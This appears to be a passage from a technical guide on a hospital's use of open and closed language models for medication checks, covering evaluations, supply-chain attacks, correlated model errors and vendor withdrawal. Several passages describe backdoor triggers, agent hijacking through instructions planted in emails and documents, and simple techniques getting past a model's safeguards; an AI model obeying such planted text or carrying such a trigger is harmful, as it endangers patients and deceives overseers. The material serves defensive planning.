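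The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, as in a model that prints one fixed sentence. A model that silently drops a drug would be harder to catch, because its list is different for every patient. As with guard models, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms at scale. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would flag about 1,000 of Qwen's 100,000 derivatives. That matters less to the hospital, which has only one model to scan and can pick another if the first is flagged. A clean scan doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

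A simple safeguard is to have ordinary code search each record for every name in the standard dictionary of medicines and compare the results with the model's list. The code has no hidden trigger, so it would flag warfarin if the model had left it out, whether because of a planted phrase or an ordinary error. It would also flag a drug that the patient stopped taking in March, so the pharmacist would have more to read.

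### What government tests cover

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, tests Chinese open-weight models and publishes the results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) evaluated a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months before. The table gives some of the scores out of 100.

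| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, CAISI's private programming test | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench, building attacks on software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

PortBench, the private test, is the most useful for judging the developer's claims because no developer could have trained on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The hospital has the same reason to keep its test cases private.

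CAISI also ran the model much as the hospital would, downloading the weights and using servers it controlled. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its own users. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither compression nor a configuration mistake had distorted the results. Small details still mattered, as the model's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for maths.

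GLM-5.2 did well in CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a clinic's letter. CAISI planted attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. An automated system that kept generating new attacks had more success. GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as closed American models, so the hospital should still keep its limits on tool calls.

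To compare safeguards, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their vendors' extra filters switched on, but it tested GLM-5.2 without using Z.ai's own service. CAISI warns that results from that service could differ, especially for security and safeguards. Comparing complete services with a bare model is right for a hospital that plans to run the weights itself and would have to supply its own filters, though it seems unfair to Z.ai.

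Politics is another reason to read the figures before the summary. When the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick's department runs the centre and is also supposed to promote American technology. The 2026 report on GLM-5.2 is much more measured and credits the model where it did well.

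These reports go out of date quickly. By the end of July, CAISI and its British counterpart had found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks, and on September 17 CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The hospital's staff are unlikely to ask a record reader to attack anything, but other people can also download GLM-5.3 and could use it to attack the hospital's software.

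The July report has no section on planted triggers. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does have a mandate to assess "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' systems. Until it publishes such tests, a good result means only that a model did well on the tasks CAISI chose, under normal conditions.

A model's behavior can change with the language of the question. CAISI found that an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This censorship has little to do with medicine, but a hospital whose records include letters in several languages should test its model in each of them.

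### When the gateway is the weak point

The software around a model can do more damage than the model. To show how much of this software there is, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. Those projects depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code, more than any hospital could review.

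LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway for calls to models. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials to bypass the normal release process. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's real one.

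Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. According to an alert from NHS Digital, which warns English health services about such threats, PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 that day, and a hospital checking its machines should use that longer period. According to the NHS alert, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and could survive a restart.

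If the hospital had installed LiteLLM that morning without specifying a version, the attackers could have taken the key to its account with the closed model's vendor. They might also have found the password to the patient database. With that password, they could have read Margaret Ellis's full record, so the age ranges and missing names in the short form would not have protected her privacy. The hospital might not have known that it used LiteLLM, since other AI tools install it automatically, but a bill of materials would have listed it.

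Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a package of the gateway and everything it needs, were not affected by the March attack because the image used fixed versions of its components. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process and began signing its images. It also compared its recent releases with the source code and found no others that attackers had altered.

The signatures didn't prevent a second attack. On October 21, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, and this time it reached the container images as well as PyPI. A hospital that checked the signature would have found it valid, because the attackers had got into the system that did the signing. The private release for enterprise customers was unaffected. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and has since stopped relying on a stored key.

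Staying on a fixed version would have protected the hospital in both attacks, as long as it didn't upgrade on the day of the attack. Waiting a week or two before installing any new release would also help, since other users would probably find the problem first. But the hospital would then get urgent security fixes late unless it made exceptions for them. It can limit the damage further by running the gateway on its own machine, without the password to the patient database, and letting it connect only to the addresses it needs. With that setup, the malicious code in March would have found only one key and been unable to send it anywhere.

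A gateway can fail without an attacker. In March, LiteLLM also disclosed that one of its logging features could write customers' access keys into records that administrators could read. In September, a fault in how LiteLLM recorded failed requests used up the memory on one customer's servers, and thousands of requests failed over two days. Every call to the hospital's closed model passes through the gateway, so a similar fault would stop the medication checks even if both models were working.

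## How errors spread and when a second model helps

The hospital can test each part of its system separately, but a patient depends on all of them at once. Suppose the system works in five steps: finding the drugs in the record, copying the doses, filling in the form, looking for interactions and writing the warning. If each step is right 98% of the time, the chance that all five are right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 90.4%

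so about 96 of every 1,000 patients would have an error somewhere. If a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance becomes

0.996⁵ ≈ 98.0%

which leaves about 20 patients. (Outages multiply in the same way when every part has to be running.)

This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, that any error spoils the result, that someone corrects every error the checker catches, and that the checker never rejects correct work. If errors were related, the share of correct results could fall only slightly, from 90.4% to 90% if no patient ever had two errors, but it could rise to 98% if all the errors fell on the same few patients. False alarms matter more, because a checker that wrongly rejected 4% of correct steps would raise at least one false alarm for about 18% of patients.

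A single check at the end would do just as well if it caught 80% of the wrong results, because 98.1% of all results would then be right. But a late check often lacks the evidence it needs. The closed model receives only Margaret Ellis's finished list, so it can't detect that donepezil is missing, while a check against the record can.

### Two models that share mistakes

It is easy to assume that a checker catches 80% of errors, but much harder to find one that does. Suppose a second model repeats the first one's work, and each is wrong in a share p of cases. The chance that both are wrong is

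p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their errors. At 0, the errors are unrelated. At 1, the models always go wrong on the same cases. The table uses p = 5%.

| Correlation | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.16 | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 10% |

An equally accurate second model would therefore need a correlation of about 0.16 or less to catch 80% of the errors.

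When two models are both wrong, they may still give different answers, and the disagreement would alert the pharmacist. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two wrong models give the same answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

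If the errors of the hospital's two models had a correlation of 0.5, both models would be wrong in about 26 of 1,000 cases. At the same 60% rate, they would agree on the wrong answer in about 16 of those. The pharmacist would have 58 disagreements to resolve, and nothing would alert them to the 16 errors on which the models agreed.

### What the measurements show

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every program on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

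In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the original entrance test of 200 cases. When these programs were run on a million further cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

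Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting mostly protected against choosing that program by chance. This protection is useful because that program had also passed the entrance test.

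Better models don't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models on a public leaderboard. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its family correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller model 41%. The hospital shouldn't use a model to grade another model from the same family.

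Those models are old, but newer measurements support the same conclusion. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.38 on a hard set of questions and 0.46 on an easier mixture. Choosing models from different families barely lowered the correlation. With correlations like these and a 5% error rate, a second model would catch only 51% to 59% of the first one's errors.

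*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs. If medicine is similar, two models are most likely to fail together on extreme cases, such as a patient with failing kidneys who takes ten drugs.

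The correlation depends heavily on the task and the pair of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among three older closed models in a forecasting test, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 within one group of models but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. The hospital can measure this by giving both models the same test cases and counting how many of the first model's errors the second also makes.

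### Does it help to pair an open model with a closed one?

A direct test would have to compare open–closed pairs with open–open and closed–closed pairs of similar accuracy. The studies above don't do that, and nobody seems to have published one that does.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In the programming study, the least correlated pair that Nogueira and colleagues name was the open GPT-OSS and the closed Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most correlated pair they name also combined an open model with a closed one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Claude 3 Haiku. They attribute the difference to model strength, because weaker models tended to fail in similar ways.

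*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, gives more reason to hope that a second model can help. Several pairs of open-weight models reached the same verdict about 78% to 80% of the time. The open-weight models in this group were cautious and had "hard failures", in the study's terms, in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, while the more aggressive closed models had them in about 21%. A cautious model and an aggressive one might catch different mistakes, but the agreement rates don't measure how often models make the same mistakes, because they also count cases where both models were right.

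However, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding misleading details to questions from a graduate economics exam hurt the performance of open and closed models about equally. Developers of both kinds also train on much of the same public text. The hospital has good privacy reasons for pairing an open model with a closed one, but it shouldn't count the mixture itself as a safeguard against error.

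### Why voting disappoints

With three or more models, a deployer can take a majority vote, but the vote usually does worse than the best model alone. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, by a different Kim (2026), tested every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents.

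A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly for 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the majority often outvoted the model that was right.

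A vote also can't succeed when every model is wrong. If that happens on a share β of cases, then for any vote, router or cascade that picks one of the models' answers,

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of cases, and the errors of any two are unrelated, so any two fail together on 1% of cases. All three could still fail together on as many as 1% of cases, or on none.

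Choosing models that differ can reduce wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured difference with a file compressor. If two models' answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. Groups of five models chosen to differ gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. The method needs only the models' answers, so it also works on closed models. But Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, found that choosing models from a single family gave the best results relative to one model alone. They also found that enlarging the pool often made the result worse than that of its best member.

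A second model is more likely to help when it looks for errors than when it votes, because only one reviewer has to notice each error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

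Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did about as well as the mixed pair, and a lightweight reviewer was no better than the original model. The mixed pair's gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

Model ability also mattered in a larger test, reported in *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which models searched for known issues. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5% of them. Six open-weight models together found 526 different issues, or about 73%, while the closed GPT-6 Astra found 555 by itself. Pooling helped the open models a great deal, but a deployer allowed to use GPT-6 Astra would have found more issues with that model alone.

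### What combining answers can add

Combining answers can also produce a result that no single prompt would. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) proves that when several copies of one model are given different prompts, combining their answers widens the range of results a designer can obtain only if it does at least one of three things.

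- Feasibility expansion gives a result the model can't produce in one answer. If each answer mixes useful material with a different kind of unwanted material, keeping only what the answers share removes the unwanted part.
- Support expansion covers more kinds of content than any one answer. When the researchers asked for papers on computer science theory and, separately, on economics, the merged list covered both complexity theory and macroeconomics. No single prompt using those two broad subjects did.
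- Binding set contraction starts from answers at a limit of what the model can produce and combines them into one away from that limit. Lists of papers on language processing and on computer vision each contained some older methods. The papers common to both lists were nearly all about modern deep learning.

Of these mechanisms, only feasibility expansion is always enough on its own. The proof also shows that if the model has no limits on what it can produce, keeping only what the outputs share adds nothing, while merging them can still help by making up for vague prompts. A more exact prompt can sometimes do the same. When the researchers named complexity theory and macroeconomics directly, one request covered both.

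The theory covers which results a designer can obtain, not how often they are right, so the hospital still has to calculate error rates. Suppose two readings of a record each miss a particular drug 5% of the time, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A merged list misses the drug 2.6% of the time. A list of only the drugs found in both readings misses it 7.4% of the time, because a miss in either reading removes it. The merged list keeps every invented drug from either reading, but the hospital should still merge the readings because a pharmacist can strike out an invented drug and may never notice a missing one.

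### Success once and success every time

An agent's score is usually its average success over many tasks, which doesn't show whether it would succeed again on the same task. If q is the agent's chance of success on a given task, then

average success = average of q

success on all k runs = average of qᵏ

Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time on average. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so it succeeds on all eight runs of a task only 43% of the time. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other one, so it succeeds on all eight runs for 90% of tasks. The hospital should prefer the second agent because its failures are predictable, so staff can learn which cases not to give it.

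A published average fits either pattern. In the AgentBaton tests, Kimi K3 working alone solved 73.5% of long programming tasks. If it ran each task eight times, the share it solved every time could be anywhere from 8.5% to 73.5%. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) measured the difference directly in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight. That model is long out of date, but buyers should still ask for both figures.

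Repeating a run isn't the only test of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded requests and faulty tools
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its success
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

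Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have appeared since, so the finding may not hold for today's agents, but it gives the hospital a reason to run such tests.

### How teams of agents fail

Some failures come from how the parts work together, so a better model may not fix them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of agents working in teams and sorted 14 types of failure into three groups.

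Failures of system design include agents ignoring their instructions, repeating steps, losing track of the conversation or failing to recognize when to stop. Failures between agents include withholding information another agent needs, ignoring what another agent reported and guessing instead of asking for clarification. In the remaining group, the system stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

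The hospital's short form could easily cause the second kind of failure. The open-weight model's input may give good reason to doubt that a patient still takes last winter's prescription, but a form with only drug names and doses can't record that doubt. The closed model would then treat the patient as certainly still taking the drug. Adding a field with the choices "current", "stopped" and "unclear" would fix this with very little work.

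### Models that guess

That "unclear" option is useful only if the model chooses it when it should. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

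Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. If one guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives 177 wrong answers and declines 123 questions. If the other guesses on 4%, it gives 12 wrong answers and declines 288. They have the same accuracy, but the first leaves the pharmacist 177 errors that look like any other answer. (A low guessing rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score zero.)

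The hospital can work out when declining is worthwhile. The system should pass a case to a person if

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of asking

If a pharmacist's check takes five minutes and the hospital considers a missed drug interaction as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of staff time, the system should request a check whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%.

To apply this rule, the hospital needs a reliable estimate of the chance of error, and a model's own estimate may not be reliable. In the economics exam, models made more errors on the questions with misleading details than on the originals, but rated them as slightly easier. The difference in ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

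A second model's uncertainty about an answer can sometimes signal an error better than the answering model's own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, in tests on pairs of small models, this was often the case when the answering model was much weaker than the second. When the two were about equally accurate, the answering model's own uncertainty was usually the better guide.

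### When to vote, use a rule or ask a person

The hospital should use fixed rules written in code wherever someone can calculate or look up the right answer, as in the dose check and the search for drug names. The code can still contain mistakes, but they are unlikely to be the ones a language model makes, and engineers can find and correct them.

Voting makes sense for short answers that software can compare, such as whether a patient still takes a drug. The models should also be about equally good, and tests on the hospital's own cases should show that they fail on different cases. Those tests need new cases, because the group of models that did best on one test may have done so by chance, as with the cheap routers that passed an audit and then broke their contracts. If one model is clearly better than the others, the hospital should use it and have a second model check its answers for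 omissions.

A pharmacist should make the decision if the models disagree, if either one declines to answer, or if an undetected error could cause serious harm. People who see a model's answer first can also make the same mistakes, so for the riskiest patients the pharmacist should read the record before looking at the list.

Cases in which the models agree need checking too. In the earlier example, both models gave the same wrong answer in 16 of 1,000 cases, and reviewing only disagreements would miss all 16. A pharmacist who reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases in which the models agreed would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of these errors.

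## When a vendor changes, restricts or withdraws a model

The hospital can test whether its closed model is good enough now, but the vendor can still withdraw it later. How the hospital should respond depends on why the model is unavailable. An outage may end before anyone has found a replacement, whereas a retired model probably won't come back.

### Ways to lose a model

Outages usually end within hours. On June 10, 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from their network, and customers got errors for much of the day. The model hadn't changed, so customers could carry on as before once the servers recovered.

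Retirement is permanent, but vendors normally announce it in advance. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced in April that it would withdraw the model, and ended their access on July 14. A hospital that spent the first three months testing GPT-4.5 would have had less than two months left to use it.

A silent change comes without notice, like the three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025.

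Sometimes the model stays the same and the contract changes, as when Anthropic changed its data retention policy.

A vendor may also cut off particular customers. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than five days' notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. That September, Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate.

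Governments can restrict a model even when the vendor wants to sell it. The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions after a weeks-long dispute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

The hospital's downloaded open-weight model is safe from most of this, though a government could still make it illegal to use.

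### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented government order arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. Most of what follows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court ruled largely for Anthropic, but its order also lists the facts that neither side disputed.

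American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

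In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department's partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

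Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3, and the department then told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

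Other customers had much less time. The General Services Administration, which provides AI tools to other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models the same day as Trump's order. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, suspended access on March 3. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. Hospitals and drug regulators had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance, but their access to Claude was still at risk.

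### Who should limit what the model does?

Hegseth argued that the department must be free to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and that no vendor should have a veto over military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, gave a practical reason, saying Anthropic had told the department in December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of mission-critical AI. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the department.

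Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Anthropic understood how its models fail, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also objected that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons, because a vendor should say when its product isn't fit for a dangerous job. The hospital would want to know if its closed model couldn't be trusted to change doses without a pharmacist. The objection to surveillance is harder to defend, because it is partly about what the law should allow, and voters don't choose Anthropic's executives. But a standard of "all lawful uses" protects people poorly where the law is out of date. The department's best point is about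 the phone call. Nobody running an emergency service should have to ask a supplier's permission during an emergency, so the contract needs to state any limits clearly beforehand.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could control Claude after the department installed it. In a memo dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't reach an installed model and that the model doesn't change by itself. The government didn't rebut this evidence. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving.

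The government then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might "poison" future versions. This concern has some technical basis, because ordinary tests can easily miss a planted trigger. But any vendor could plant one, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of other "black box" models, so the remaining issue was whether it trusted Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

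The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In one, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on most claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the designation didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her evidence included an email about a possible new contract that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also said the department was free to choose another vendor.

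In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, and on September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorized. The September ruling didn't overturn Lin's, but it lets the department continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work.

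On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

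In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. Suppliers who read Hegseth's post in February could not have known that, and many were already looking for alternatives. The hospital should likewise expect its partners to react to an announcement before anyone knows its legal effect.

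### Why a replacement takes weeks

A gateway lets engineers switch models by changing a single line of code, but the new model may not work well in software built for the old one. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the surrounding application (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). The table covers only the respondents who said this.

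| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| It took more than a month (also counted in the row above) | 36% |
| It took almost no effort | 13% |
| The new model did at least as well as the old one | 55% |
| Performance fell and engineers reworked the application, or the company went back to the old model | 45% |

A forced replacement could easily be harder than the changes in the survey. The survey had no question about why companies changed models, but many probably did so by choice and at a convenient time. After a retirement or a ban, the hospital couldn't go back to the old model if the new one did badly.

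Prompts are one reason for the extra work, because an instruction that fixed a problem in the old model can cause a dangerous error in the new one. Suppose the hospital's old model kept repeating itself, so the engineers told it to mention each drug only once. A new model might follow that instruction too literally and report warfarin's interaction with the antibiotic but omit its interaction with another drug.

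Changing the model can cause similar trouble with tools. The hospital's program might be built to read warnings marked "minor", "moderate" or "severe". If the new model writes "moderate to severe", the program might reject the warning or, worse, drop it without reporting an error.

The tests also need review. The cases and the pharmacists' agreed answers remain valid, but the engineers may have chosen the cases to catch the old model's typical errors, so a new model with different weaknesses could pass and still do badly in use. Any confidence score that decides when to call a pharmacist also needs a new threshold, because answers scored at 90% confidence may be right more often with one model than with another.

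Extra training on one model doesn't carry over to its replacement. PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told VentureBeat that the company now does less extra training, partly because it has to repeat it for each new model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, said executives often wrongly assume that a newer model will give better results. Box tests models together with the software around them to see which combinations work.

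Peter Leeb of Veritone, which builds software for switching between models, is more optimistic. He argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI requires flexible orchestration over risky model lock-in* that a well-designed system can change models without anyone rebuilding a workflow. The survey suggests that few companies have managed this. Still, his advice that companies keep comparing models on their own data is sound, and the hospital already has the test cases to do it.

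### What the hospital falls back on

Since a replacement may take weeks, the hospital needs something that works in the meantime. It could prepare four levels of service.

1. In normal use, the hospital calls a pinned version of the closed model, meaning a particular dated release. If it asked for "latest" instead, the vendor could switch it to a new model without warning. Pinning doesn't prevent faults on the vendor's servers, and it stops working when the vendor retires that version.
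2. If the closed model fails, an open-weight model on the hospital's servers takes over the interaction check. The engineers have written a separate prompt for it and tested it on the same cases. They also send it a few real lists every day, so they find out that it has broken before they need it.
3. If neither model works, the system switches to a reduced mode. Ordinary code checks the doses and looks up each pair of drugs in standard interaction tables. It can't judge a whole combination, so patients with long lists or failing kidneys wait for a pharmacist.
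4. If the hospital's own servers fail, pharmacists do the whole check by hand. For 40 discharges at 15 minutes each, they need ten hours of staff time in one afternoon, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whom to call in and which patients go first.

The program should switch to the standby automatically when requests fail or time out, when answers stop fitting the expected format, or when the closed model starts failing the invented cases that the hospital mixes in with real ones. A person should decide when to switch back, after checking that the closed model works properly again.

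The standby may have to run for weeks after a ban, so it should come from a different company. The hospital should also consider whether one government order could cover both models. An American hospital with a Chinese open-weight model on standby would be taking a political risk, since House committees were already recommending American alternatives in November 2026.

### How much uptime does a second model add?

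Suppose the closed service works 99.5% of the time and the standby works 99% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down for

0.5% × 1% = 0.005%

of the time, so at least one is working 99.995% of the time. The hospital would be without a model for about 26 minutes a year, compared with nearly 44 hours if it had only the closed service.

That changes if every request goes through one gateway. If the gateway works 99.9% of the time, the hospital can reach a model only

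99.9% × 99.995% ≈ 99.9%

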